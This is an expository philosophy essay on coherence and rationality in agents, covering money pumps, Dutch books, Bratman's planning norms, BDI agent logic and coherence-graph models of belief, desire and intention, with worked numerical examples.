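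No set of utilities can represent these preferences. The large house would need a higher number than the medium one, the medium one a higher number than the small one, and the small one a higher number than the large one, so the large house would need a higher number than itself. Ramsey's method therefore cannot be applied to her preferences, at least those about houses.

She could also lose money. Suppose she starts with the lease on the small house and would pay a $10 fee to act on any of her preferences.

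1. She pays $10 to exchange the small house for the medium one.
2. She pays $10 to exchange the medium house for the large one.
3. She pays $10 to exchange the large house for the small one.

She has the house she started with and $30 less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a dealer could repeat the trades for as long as she had money and kept her preferences. She is worse off by her own standards, regardless of which house anyone else thinks is best, because she would rather have the small house and the $30 than the small house alone. Yet she lost the $30 by doing what she preferred at every step.

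She might avoid the pump by seeing where the exchanges are heading and refusing the first one, or she might never meet such a dealer. Davidson has his tenant defend herself differently. When he asks which house she would take if all three were available, she says the large one. He objects that she prefers the small house to the large one. She replies that she does so only when those two are on offer without the medium house, and that she prefers the large one when all three are available. If such a tenant could choose among all three houses throughout, she would keep the large house once she had it, and the pump would stop.

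In effect, she is treating "the large house when the medium one is available" and "the large house when it isn't" as different things to want. Sometimes that is reasonable. A guest may take an apple when there are two in the bowl but leave it when there is only one, because she doesn't want to take the last one. But if we let people divide up their options as finely as they please, no pattern of choices will count as circular. Lewis had the same problem with the man who walks into a wall. We need a limit on which differences a person can sensibly care about, and the mathematics doesn't supply one.

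Another reason not to read too much into money pumps is that they work only on someone who has preferences. The dealer can plan his exchanges only because he knows which house the tenant prefers in each pair, even though she has no overall ranking of the houses. A circle of three preferences in an otherwise orderly person is therefore a defect in someone who has desires, not evidence that she has none. If her preferences about everything went in circles and also changed from hour to hour, we would have much more trouble saying what she wanted, but the dealer would also have trouble planning his exchanges.

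### A Dutch book

Beliefs can be incoherent in a similar way. Suppose Ravi is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not. He regards $0.60 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells him both, he pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain (costs $0.60) | wins $0.40 | loses $0.60 |
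| Bet on no rain (costs $0.60) | loses $0.60 | wins $0.40 |
| Total | loses $0.20 | loses $0.20 |

Ravi pays $1.20 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $1, so he loses $0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If his degrees of belief had added up to 1, he would have broken even on these two bets, because together they would have cost him $1.

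The argument assumes that Ravi will buy each bet at the price he thinks fair, and that buying one won't make him less willing to buy the other. In real life he might add up the prices and refuse. Davidson mentions Dutch books only briefly and says that they need "plenty of questionable assumptions". But even if Ravi never bets, his two prices can't both be fair, because the two bets together guarantee him $1. The sure loss makes this contradiction in how he values things easy to see.

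But someone can avoid every Dutch book and still have absurd beliefs. A man who is 99% sure that rabbits are birds and 1% sure that they are not has degrees of belief that add up to 1, so his bets on rabbits would not guarantee a loss. Given everything else he must know, we would doubt that he believes this, as with Dennett's caller from the bar. This is why Davidson and Lewis need charity to cover more than consistency.

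### How much incoherence people can get away with

Real people are often like Ravi. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to people a woman called Linda, who had been very concerned with social justice as a student. Most of them thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

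It also leads to a Dutch book. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 10% chance that she is a bank teller. He pays $0.20 for a $1 bet that she is a feminist bank teller and sells a $1 bet that she is a bank teller for $0.10. He loses $0.10 if she is both, because the two payouts cancel, and also if she is not a bank teller, because neither bet pays out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, he loses $1.10.

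Stephen Stich used evidence of this kind against Dennett in the 1980s. He argued that if having beliefs required a rational mind, we could not describe people's mistakes in terms of what they believe, yet we do so all the time. We don't conclude, for example, that the people in the Linda experiment had no beliefs about Linda. Dennett could weaken his standard until ordinary people met it, but then it would look less like a standard of rationality than a requirement that believers reason much as we do, mistakes included. Stich thought that this was closer to the truth, and that we attribute beliefs to others by comparing them with ourselves.

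Dennett replies that we assume perfect rationality only as a starting point. We suppose that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, then weaken this assumption as we learn more. He grants that failures of rationality raise "particularly knotty problems" and that there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes when they occur. The Linda experiment shows why he might say so. Perhaps people really did think Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Or perhaps, seeing the two descriptions side by side, they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Their answers fit both interpretations, and they may never have had a settled view about which they meant. But Dennett's reply is less convincing when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake and can explain how he reached it.

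In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak tried to say how much rationality is enough for an agent to have beliefs. He argued that perfect consistency is out of reach for any finite creature. If having beliefs required it, no finite creature would have any. For example, checking 100 unrelated beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion rows a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. There are often quicker methods, but no one knows of one that is quick in every case.

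Cherniak also rejected the opposite view, that someone can have any set of beliefs and do nothing about them. He held that a believer must carry out some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences and actions that are appropriate given her beliefs and desires. She must likewise remove some of the inconsistencies that arise.

The people in the Linda experiment easily meet this condition, and it keeps what is plausible in Davidson's argument about ice and rain. Its weakness is the word "some", which leaves a great deal open. But perhaps we should not expect a precise number. Davidson also treats rationality as a matter of degree. The more irrational we suppose someone to be, the less clear it is how to describe any of his attitudes, including the sensible ones.

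Davidson gives an example of how much error a coherent mind can hold. One afternoon, when he was teaching at Princeton, he walked into what he thought was his house and found his neighbour's wife there. She offered him a drink, which he thought kind of her. He noticed that the furniture was in different places and supposed that his wife had moved it. Then he saw that much of it was new, and finally that the room was a mirror image of his own. He was in the house next door. He had explained away each strange fact, when he should have asked much sooner whether he was in the right house. Davidson was breaking his own rules for weighing evidence, but we can easily say what he believed at each stage because the rest of his beliefs were in good order.

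Harder cases involve a person who knows he is being irrational. Davidson describes staying up late to argue about politics with a friend. He knows he won't change his friend's mind, isn't enjoying himself, and thinks it would be better to stop. Davidson explains this by saying that a mind can have partly independent divisions, each with its own supporting beliefs and desires, and that something in one division can cause something in another without being a reason for it. The same thing happens between people. If I grow a beautiful flower to tempt you into my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but it isn't your reason for coming.

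Davidson requires each division of the mind to be more consistent than the whole. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, attacks this kind of view by describing mental modules that are highly irrational. If such a module could have beliefs and desires, charity would be the wrong way to find them. Davidson could answer that such a disorderly module has no beliefs and is only a blind force acting on the rest of the mind, but this assumes what Gibson disputes. Davidson would need the argument from content to support his answer. On that argument, a belief must have enough of the right neighbours, and even a very irrational module might provide them.

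### Coherence as a rule that agents can break

Another response to human incoherence is that coherence is a norm. People who contradict themselves have broken a rule, and the rule applies to them because they have beliefs. Similarly, someone who moves a bishop like a knight breaks the rules of chess only if he is playing chess.

Davidson thinks a person must reason consistently most of the time to have beliefs at all, so when he contradicts himself he departs from a standard that is already his own. Davidson's father, when accused of contradicting himself, would sometimes reply that he would contradict himself if he wanted to. Davidson thinks nobody can really opt out of consistency in this way.

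John Broome has worked out what such norms say. On his account rationality requires, in a phrase that Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, quotes, "proper order in your mind". It tells you how your attitudes should be related, without telling you which ones to have. This matters for how we state the rule against contradiction. We might say:

- If you believe that the library is open, you ought not to believe that it is closed.

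But suppose you do believe that it is open, and you are wrong. The rule now tells you not to believe the truth. Broome gives the "ought" a wide scope, so that it governs the combination:

- You ought not to believe both that the library is open and that it is closed.

You can obey this rule by giving up either belief. Similar rules connect different kinds of attitude. For example, you ought not to believe that you ought to see a doctor without intending to see one, and you can fix this by forming the intention or giving up the belief.

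Niko Kolodny agrees that rationality requires coherence, but doubts that we have any reason to be coherent for its own sake. Suppose you believe the library is open, then see a notice on its door saying that it is closed. The notice gives you a reason to stop believing that it is open. Stopping also removes the contradiction, but it is hard to see what further reason you had to stop. You would have been just as coherent if you had ignored the notice and gone on believing that the library was open.

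Kolodny's doubt is serious for anyone who thinks we should value coherence in itself, but it does not affect the claim that a creature needs some coherence to have beliefs. Davidson requires thinkers to follow the basic rules most of the time, whether or not they have a reason to. He regrets saying that everyone "subscribes" to these rules, because the word suggests that people could have decided not to.

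The rules so far have covered belief and intention. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that desires are exempt. In a passage that Verdejo quotes, Hume claimed that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not offend against reason. Verdejo partly disagrees. He thinks that our desires should be consistent with each other, though he does not say which things we should want. His example is Theresa, who knows a great deal about politics and sincerely says both that she wants Britain to leave the European Union and that she wants it to remain. Her friends stop taking her seriously on the subject.

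Verdejo's rule, like Broome's, has a wide scope: one ought not to want something and at the same time want it not to happen. Breaking the rule makes a person less rational in that respect, though she may still be rational overall. His main argument is that someone who grasps what she wants must be sensitive to what it involves. If she wants a wall to be green but denies wanting it to be coloured, we would wonder whether she understood what she wanted. This applies Davidson's argument about ice to a desire.

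The obvious objection is that mixed feelings are normal. Patricia Marino describes someone who wants a friend to win a competition, because she is a friend, and also wants her not to win, because they are competing for the same prize. Verdejo replies that if the friend asked "Do you want me to win?", it would not be reasonable to answer "Yes, and I also want you not to". He thinks that someone with such mixed feelings has reasons on both sides and has not yet made up her mind. But a friend who asks that question probably wants to know what the other person wants on balance. "Part of me does and part of me doesn't" would be a sensible answer, and most friends would understand it. Verdejo's example is therefore better evidence that we owe other people a settled answer than that our desires must be consistent before we give one.

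Verdejo's rule also allows some desires that the agent knows can't both be satisfied. Michael Bratman says that he could rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a chapter today, while knowing that he can't do both. Verdejo agrees, because the content of neither desire rules out the other. They conflict only given what Bratman knows about how long things take. Similarly, Omar didn't break the rule by wanting to hear a band and see his sister on the same evening. He went wrong when he bought the concert ticket and then booked the flight, because he was then planning to do two things that he knew he couldn't do together.

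## What keeps an agent's goals and plans consistent

Most people in Omar's position would have remembered the concert before booking the flight. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that whatever keeps a mind's plans consistent in this way is part of what makes it the mind of an agent. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues that coherence follows automatically from some accounts of agency, while others have to add it as a separate requirement.

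### Wanting food and wanting status

Shea uses "coherence" loosely, to mean that an agent should not act in self-defeating ways. In his April 2026 summary, *Representation and Agency*, he gives the example of wanting both food and social status. At a buffet, he holds back from gorging himself because his friends would think less of him. To keep this up all evening, he has to weigh food against status in roughly the same way from one moment to the next.

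Suppose a woman gives up three helpings of food to gain one point of status. A minute later, food matters more to her, and she gives up the point to get one helping back. Each choice served what she cared about most when she made it, but she now has two fewer helpings than she started with and no more status. Davidson's tenant, whose preferences went in a circle, lost money in a similar way, but this woman's preferences only changed over time. Better reasoning about how to achieve her ends would not have helped her, because she made no mistake about means.

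An interpretationist (Shea says "instrumentalist") attributes beliefs and desires only where behaviour forms a sensible pattern, so anything that qualifies is already fairly coherent. For example, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts an AI system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, and adds that we may be more willing to call a system an agent if it achieves "coherent goals" across many environments. Shea calls a tendency defined purely by behaviour "outcome-directedness" and reserves "goal-directedness" for systems that actually represent their goals internally and use those representations to compute what to do.

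Realists about representation can identify goal-like internal states one at a time. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that such a state is a representation if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and is not tied to any particular behaviour. A state that got a rat to food whether it had to run, swim or press a lever would be a natural candidate. We could establish this without knowing the rat's other goals, and a second state might meet the same condition for keeping the rat away from the place where the food is. The rat would then have two real goals that conflict, and the conflict might keep it from acting effectively.

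The realists Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that fallible rational agents must have real representations, partly because an agent can learn from a mistake only if it has misrepresented something. But this doesn't show that everything with representations is rational, so Shea's realist still has to add coherence as a further condition on agency.

In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon conclude from Shea's paper that realists should perhaps attribute representations to an agent all together instead of one by one. Shea himself makes a weaker claim, that realists need to require coherence for agency but not for representation. On his view, the rat with two opposed states would really represent both goals but would be less of an agent. Davidson's argument about ice, if it works, would support Sprevak and Fallon's claim.

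Shea treats agency as a matter of degree with several dimensions, one of which is how sophisticated the system's mechanisms for coherence are. This is his reply to the objection that he has only described what makes an agent successful, since someone who keeps defeating his own purposes seems to be a bad agent rather than less of one. A graded view is easier to accept than an all-or-nothing test, though it settles less. It also ranks agents better than behaviour alone would. Omar sometimes undoes his own work, which the magnetic bacteria that swim downwards all their lives never do. But he has dozens of goals and usually manages to reconcile them, whereas the bacteria have nothing to reconcile. As Shea points out, the threat of incoherence grows as the machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex.

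Shea thinks that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked what keeps an agent's goals and plans consistent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, for instance, Dung grades systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on their surroundings, long-term planning and acting for reasons, but not separately on coherence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. It finds problems with both behavioural and mechanistic tests of goal-directedness and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If that is right, a realist about goals will struggle to show that a system has two goals, let alone explain what reconciles them.

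### Settled plans

Michael Bratman's planning theory describes one way people keep their goals and plans coherent. While Omar only wants to hear the band, the concert is one of several things he might do. Once he *intends* to go, he treats the question as settled, tends not to reopen it, and starts working out how to get there and whom to take.

People rarely plan everything at once, because they don't have the time or the knowledge. Omar decides to go on Friday but puts off deciding how to get there. As *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains, a planner with a partial plan like this must still work out the means, and his other plans act as a "filter" on the solutions. If Omar has lent his bicycle to a neighbour for Friday, he doesn't have to weigh the merits of cycling. The same filter should have kept him from booking a flight for that evening.

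Bratman lists four norms that guide this kind of thinking:

- **Consistency:** it must be possible to carry out all of one's plans together, if one's beliefs are true.
- **Agglomeration:** someone who intends one thing and intends another should be able to combine them into an intention to do both.
- **Means-end coherence:** someone who intends an end should settle on the means he believes necessary, in time for them to work.
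- **Stability:** one should not keep reconsidering without cause.

According to a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman regards these as demands of practical rationality, so a person who disregards them shows himself to be incompetent at working out what to do. Desires don't have to meet these demands, so Omar's two wishes were not the problem.

These norms require plans to fit the planner's beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic and drink them fits her desire and her belief. On some theories she has no reason to drink the mixture, though she certainly has a motivating reason, and her plans could be fully consistent until she tastes it.

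### The two video games

Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that the norm of consistency conflicts with what he calls the Simple View, the natural idea that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

His example is an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he has to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked, so that hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, both games shut down and he hits neither. He knows all this. Hitting either target earns a reward, and both are hard to hit, so he tries to hit both.

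Suppose he has a 40% chance of hitting the target if he plays only one game. If he plays both, his attention is divided, and his chance of hitting each target falls to 30%, including the risk of a shutdown. He can't hit both targets, so we can add the two chances. Playing both games is sensible because it gives him a 60% chance of a reward instead of 40%.

Suppose he hits the left target. He was trying to hit it and did so through skill, so he hit it intentionally. According to the Simple View, he must therefore have intended to hit it. But his attitude to the right target was the same, so he must have intended to hit that one too. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which the norm of consistency forbids. Yet he has done nothing irrational, so Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The man intended something less specific, such as to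 hit one of the targets, and intentionally hit the left one in doing so. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, describes this as the difference between the acts an agent intends and the acts he does in fulfilling an intention.

The example also shows that a good mechanism for coherence would allow some pairs of incompatible pursuits. If Omar had booked both the concert and the flight because he didn't know whether his sister would be free, he would have been hedging, like the player. The problem arises when he tells his sister that he is coming and also tells a friend to meet him at the concert hall.

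Other philosophers suggest instead that the player in cases like this may intend to hit each target, and that inconsistent intentions can therefore be rational. Bratman traces an early version of this challenge to Hugh McCann, and credits Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny with developing it. Kolodny calls coherence that serves no further purpose "psychic tidiness". Bratman (2016) admits that inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem the better way to pursue one's ends, and that plans need some justification for being stricter than desires. He looks for that justification in how planning helps creatures with limited time and attention to organize their lives over time, coordinate with each other, and govern themselves.

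That is a good reason to have the habit of consistent planning. It is a weaker reason to be consistent on the rare occasions when inconsistency would work better, since a useful habit can have bad results in a particular case. But the habit is enough to explain why people's plans mostly fit together.

### Programs that plan

Computer scientists used Bratman's theory as a design for software. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program keeps separate records of its beliefs, its possible goals and its commitments. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) explains that the program's desires may conflict, as when someone wants to eat chocolate and also to lose weight, and that an intention results from selecting among them.

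Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff worked out a logic for such programs in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). BEL(*p*), GOAL(*p*) and INTEND(*p*) mean that the agent believes *p*, has *p* as a goal and intends *p*. Goals are desires that the agent has chosen to pursue, and unlike desires in general, they must be consistent. Time branches into several possible futures. "Inevitable" means "in every future from here", "optional" means "in at least one", and ◇*p* means that *p* is true sooner or later.

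Two constraints connect the attitudes:

- INTEND(optional ◇*p*) → GOAL(optional ◇*p*)
- GOAL(optional ◇*p*) → BEL(optional ◇*p*)

If an agent intends that some future should contain *p*, it also has this as a goal, and if it has this goal, it believes that there is such a future. Other rules stop the agent from intending both *p* and not-*p*, and let it combine two intentions into one (Bratman's agglomeration).

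These rules are enough to catch Omar's mistake. Let *c* be "Omar hears the band" and *s* be "Omar sees his sister that evening". He intends to bring about both:

1. INTEND(inevitable ◇*c*) and INTEND(inevitable ◇*s*).
2. He can combine these, and if every future contains both events then at least one does, so INTEND(optional (◇*c* ∧ ◇*s*)).
3. By the first constraint, GOAL(optional (◇*c* ∧ ◇*s*)).
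4. By the second, BEL(optional (◇*c* ∧ ◇*s*)).

But Omar believes that no future contains both, and the logic does not permit contradictory beliefs. So no agent that obeys the rules can have Omar's beliefs and both of his intentions. The video-game player avoids this problem because "I will hit the left target or the right one" leads to no such contradiction.

The logic doesn't require an agent to intend everything it expects to result from its plans. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt need not intend the pain.

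Rao and Georgeff also describe how long an agent should keep an intention. A "blindly committed" agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" agent gives up as well if it stops believing that success is possible:

INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U (BEL(*p*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*p*))]

Here U means "until" and ∨ means "or". An "open-minded" agent may drop the intention once it no longer has the goal. Clara, who gave up Spanish for the guitar and then went back to Spanish, could claim to be open-minded, since she lost interest each time before she switched. So a rule about when to drop intentions gives little protection against goals that keep changing.

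In *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995), Rao and Georgeff turned to working systems, including one for managing air traffic at Sydney airport. They describe a program that repeatedly lists its options, chooses among them, adds the choice to its intentions, carries out a step, looks for new events, and drops any intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

The logic describes an agent that is already consistent, and a programmer still has to write the part that chooses what to do. An agent in this logic also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real program could do, as Cherniak's truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows shows. Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, criticize BDI programs for often lacking a good way to choose among desires. The strongest desire may not fit the agent's beliefs or its other aims. The program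 may discover a conflict only when it is forming an intention, and then has to abandon the plan and try another, which they call "very ad-hoc". This is probably good enough for many purposes, since abandoning a plan wastes only some computing time if the program hasn't yet acted on it. But the program checks one plan at a time and never works out which beliefs, desires and intentions would fit together best.

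### Scoring a whole set of attitudes

Joseph and colleagues propose choosing an agent's goals and plans all together. They take the idea from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who treats coherence as a problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

Picture each belief, desire and intention as a point, or node, with links between some of them. Each link has a weight, written ζ, between −1 and 1. It is positive if the two attitudes support each other and negative if they conflict. The agent then divides the nodes into an accepted set *A* and a rejected set. A positive link is satisfied if both its nodes are on the same side, and a negative link is satisfied if they are on opposite sides. The strength of a division is

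σ(*A*) = (sum of |ζ| over the satisfied links) ÷ (number of links)

and the coherence of the whole graph is the highest strength that any division achieves.

Felix is at Shea's buffet, and his graph has four nodes:

- F: he wants more food
- R: he wants his friends' respect
- M: he believes they will think less of him if he takes a third plate
- P: he intends to take a third plate

In this example, the link between F and P is +0.6, since the plate would satisfy his hunger. R and M together count against the plate, so the link between R and P is −0.4 and the link between M and P is −0.7. Thagard holds that premises used together support each other, so the link between R and M is +0.3.

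There are 16 ways to choose an accepted set. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets doesn't change which links are satisfied, so we only need to check the eight in which Felix accepts R.

| Accepted | Rejected | Satisfied weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, M | F, P | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.0 | 0.500 |
| R, M, F | P | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.350 |
| R, F, P | M | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.325 |
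| R | M, F, P | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.250 |
| R, M, F, P | none | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.225 |
| R, P | M, F | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| R, F | M, P | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| R, M, P | F | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Two divisions tie for best, each with a strength of 0.5. In one, Felix keeps his concern for his friends' respect and his belief that they would mind, and gives up both the plate and the wish for more food. In the other, he keeps the plate and the wish for more food, and gives up the concern and the belief.

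Joseph and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by preferring the set that contains intuitively obvious propositions, the set whose members are more strongly connected to each other, or the larger set. Here the sets are the same size, and strength of connection favours the food and the plate, by 0.6 to 0.3. Felix will put the plate down only if his belief about his friends counts as obvious.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that earns a point for each move and has to recharge by plugging itself in. Its one lasting desire is for points. It believes that moving earns points and uses energy, and that plugging in provides energy. The program uses this desire and these beliefs to derive desires to move, to have energy and to plug in. The robot moves while its need for energy is at 0.5 or below on a scale from 0 to 1, and recharges when the need reaches 0.6.

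This is sensible behaviour, but a one-line rule to recharge when the need passes 0.5 would have produced it too. The robot also wants only one thing for its own sake, so it never faces a conflict like the one between food and status. Oddly, coherence is about 0.65 when the robot has just recharged and about 0.98 when its battery is flat, because by then its intention to move has faded to nothing and so nothing conflicts with recharging. A high score therefore means that the robot's attitudes fit together, but it is little evidence of how well things are going.

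### Believing what one would like to be true

Joseph and colleagues accept that an agent of this kind may discard beliefs that contradict a decision it has made. They compare this to cognitive dissonance, the psychological theory that people adjust their beliefs to justify what they have done. People do seem to behave like this, but it is alarming as advice on how to think, because one way to make a belief fit a desire is to believe whatever one would like to be true.

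Felix's graph shows how easily this can happen. If we require him to accept both desires, because he really has both, the best of the four remaining divisions has a strength of 0.35. In it, he wants the food, wants respect, believes his friends would mind, and leaves the plate alone. Now suppose he gets hungrier, which raises the link between F and P from 0.6 to 0.9. Leaving the plate still has a strength of 0.35, but taking it and rejecting the belief about his friends now satisfies links worth 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, for a strength of 0.40. Felix takes the plate and decides that nobody minds, though his friends haven't changed and the only difference is how strongly his hunger supports the plan.

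The problem arises because the links work the same way in both directions, while beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. If Felix's plan conflicts with what he believes, he can give up the plan, but the conflict is not evidence that the belief is false. Expected utility avoids this problem by keeping beliefs and desires separate. Lena raised her estimate of her chance of getting an opera ticket because of what a friend told her, and wanting the ticket more would not have raised it.

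In his dissertation, *Belief-Desire Coherence* (2003), the philosopher Steve Petersen holds that good thinking ultimately serves a creature's basic aims, and that the creature must be able to measure its success from the inside. A comforting falsehood might seem to meet that standard. Petersen answers this objection by arguing that coherence has foundations in "default" thoughts, which come with the creature's basic design. The creature has to work around these thoughts when it makes its attitudes more coherent.

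To see how this could help, suppose that perception gives Felix a belief he cannot reject, that his friends exchanged a look when he took his second plate. Let this support M with a weight of 0.8. There are now five links. With the hungrier Felix:

- leaving the plate: 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2, a strength of 0.44
- taking it and admitting that they mind: 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, a strength of 0.40
- taking it and denying that they mind: 1.6, a strength of 0.32

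He leaves the plate. But if the look was ambiguous and supports M by only 0.1, leaving the plate falls to 0.30 and denial stays at 0.32, so he deceives himself. Default thoughts therefore limit wishful thinking only where the evidence is strong, and people seem most prone to it where the evidence is weak. Petersen's reply may thus describe human minds well, but it is less satisfying as a standard for good thinking. The reply also relies on the defaults being sound. A creature designed to have a flattering view of itself could be very coherent and badly wrong. Petersen could answer that such a creature would tend to fail in its basic aims, though the creature might take a long time to find out.

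A simpler remedy is to settle beliefs by the evidence first, and then use coherence only to choose among desires and intentions. This means giving up Thagard's hope of treating all three in the same way, but Felix's case suggests that beliefs need separate treatment.

### How much coherence is enough

None of these mechanisms makes anyone perfectly coherent. Shea says substantial incoherence is normal in human action, and he gives no figure for how much is acceptable.

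Finding the most coherent division of a large graph would take too much computation in any case. Each new node doubles the number of ways to divide a graph, so Felix's four nodes give 8 divisions to compare and 40 nodes would give about 550 billion. Joseph and colleagues used an approximation for their robot because nobody knows a method that is quick for every graph. *Accuracy and Coherence* discusses a similar trade-off, in which a less accurate way of thinking can be the rational choice if it saves resources for other things. For example, it makes sense for Omar to check his calendar before he books a flight, but checking it before he buys a sandwich would be wasted effort.

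Shea cares about coherence because a system without it is less able to achieve any of its goals. This suggests a rough standard. Perhaps an agent is coherent enough if pursuing some of its goals doesn't generally stop it from making progress on the others. A woman torn between her job and her children may work late on Tuesday and leave early on Wednesday. She feels pulled in two directions and gives both less than she would like, but she is making progress with both. She is much better off than the woman at the buffet, who ended up two helpings down and gained nothing.

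Whether an agent counts as coherent depends on how long we watch. A smoker who quits every January and starts again every February looks steady for most of the year but self-defeating over ten years. Yet she notices the conflict, regrets it, throws away her cigarettes and asks her friends not to offer her any. Shea wants agents to have mechanisms for coherence as well as some actual coherence. The smoker plainly has the mechanisms, so we can count her as a fairly sophisticated agent who is failing at one thing. If her resolutions never affected what she did, though, it would be hard to call them mechanisms for coherence.

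## Whether every belief must be usable with every desire

Agents can normally use a belief they formed while pursuing one desire to pursue others. Ana learned that there was a postbox outside the bakery when she had a letter to post, but she can use the same belief to give a stranger directions or to choose a place to meet a friend.

Some philosophers hold the demanding view that a state is a belief only if it can combine with any of the agent's other beliefs and serve any desire she might have. On this view, a creature that could use a piece of information for only one purpose would not believe it, so the information could not combine with a desire to give the creature a reason.

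### The rat and the poison

The philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who does the same. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, develops the comparison. The rat once ate the food and fell ill, so we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief might avoid the food too. But he might also keep it away from his family, feed it to them, take small, increasing doses to build up resistance, or take one moderate dose to get out of an obligation. What he does depends on his other beliefs and desires, whereas the rat just avoids the food.

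Wright concludes that calling the rat's state a belief adds nothing to saying that the food made the rat ill and that it now avoids it. He would begin to reconsider if the rat moved some food to a rival's feeding place, stopped its young from eating it, and put a little in the experimenter's tea.

One objection is that some genuine beliefs have few uses. The philosopher John Campbell gave the example of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that someone who knows the plot may recount it, lie about it or keep quiet, depending on what she wants. So even a belief about a trivial subject can pass the test.

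### Beliefs and isolated information

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. He contrasted them with "subdoxastic" states, which carry information and help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

His main example is grammar. A speaker of English can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, without being able to say how she knows. Suppose she does this using a rule, *r*, stored in her brain, and later becomes convinced that if *r* is a rule of English, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist with the same conviction who also believed that *r* is a rule of English would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the ordinary speaker does not, even though she relies on *r* whenever she judges a sentence.

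Bela Julesz's experiments on vision supply another case. He showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye. The patterns were identical except that he had shifted a patch of one sideways. People saw the patch in front of or behind the other dots, so their visual systems must have registered the shift. But that information could lead them only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other features of what they saw. If they had read the size of the shift off an instrument, they could have combined it with anything else they believed.

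A third case is less clear. E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't identify any difference. Suppose one of them noticed that her earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph. He probably wouldn't infer that several of her features were larger, though he would if he believed that her pupils were. However, he might well notice the pupils if someone asked about them. Stich thinks the question would then give him a new belief, not bring an old one to mind.

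Stich's other test was that we can usually become conscious of our beliefs and report them. He did not claim that people draw every inference open to them, or even that they could. The demanding view is stronger than his because it replaces his "almost" with "any".

Evans drew the same contrast and extended it to desires. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes him as writing that a speaker's tacit knowledge of her language is "not even potentially at the service of any other project". Wright asks which desire would combine with a stored rule to make a speaker understand a sentence, and what else she would do with the rule if she wanted something different. He finds no answer, and thinks the stored rule is an even worse candidate for belief than the rat's state.

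### The generality constraint

Evans also proposed a condition on thinking called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, if Ana can think that Omar is late and that Clara is bored, she can also think that Omar is bored, even if she doesn't believe it.

An animal might have one inner alarm for a leopard on the ground and another for an eagle overhead. If it could not represent a leopard overhead, even with one in the tree above it, its alarms would lack the structure that Evans requires. "Leopard on the ground" would be a single signal for the animal, even though our description of it has parts.

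Evans proposed a test for such structure in language. A tiny language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences. A speaker might have a separate ability for each sentence, or twenty abilities, one for each word, that she combines in pairs. In the second case, she should understand new combinations of familiar words without further teaching. If she lost one word through illness, she should tend to lose all ten sentences containing it. We could look for the same pattern in what an animal can learn and forget.

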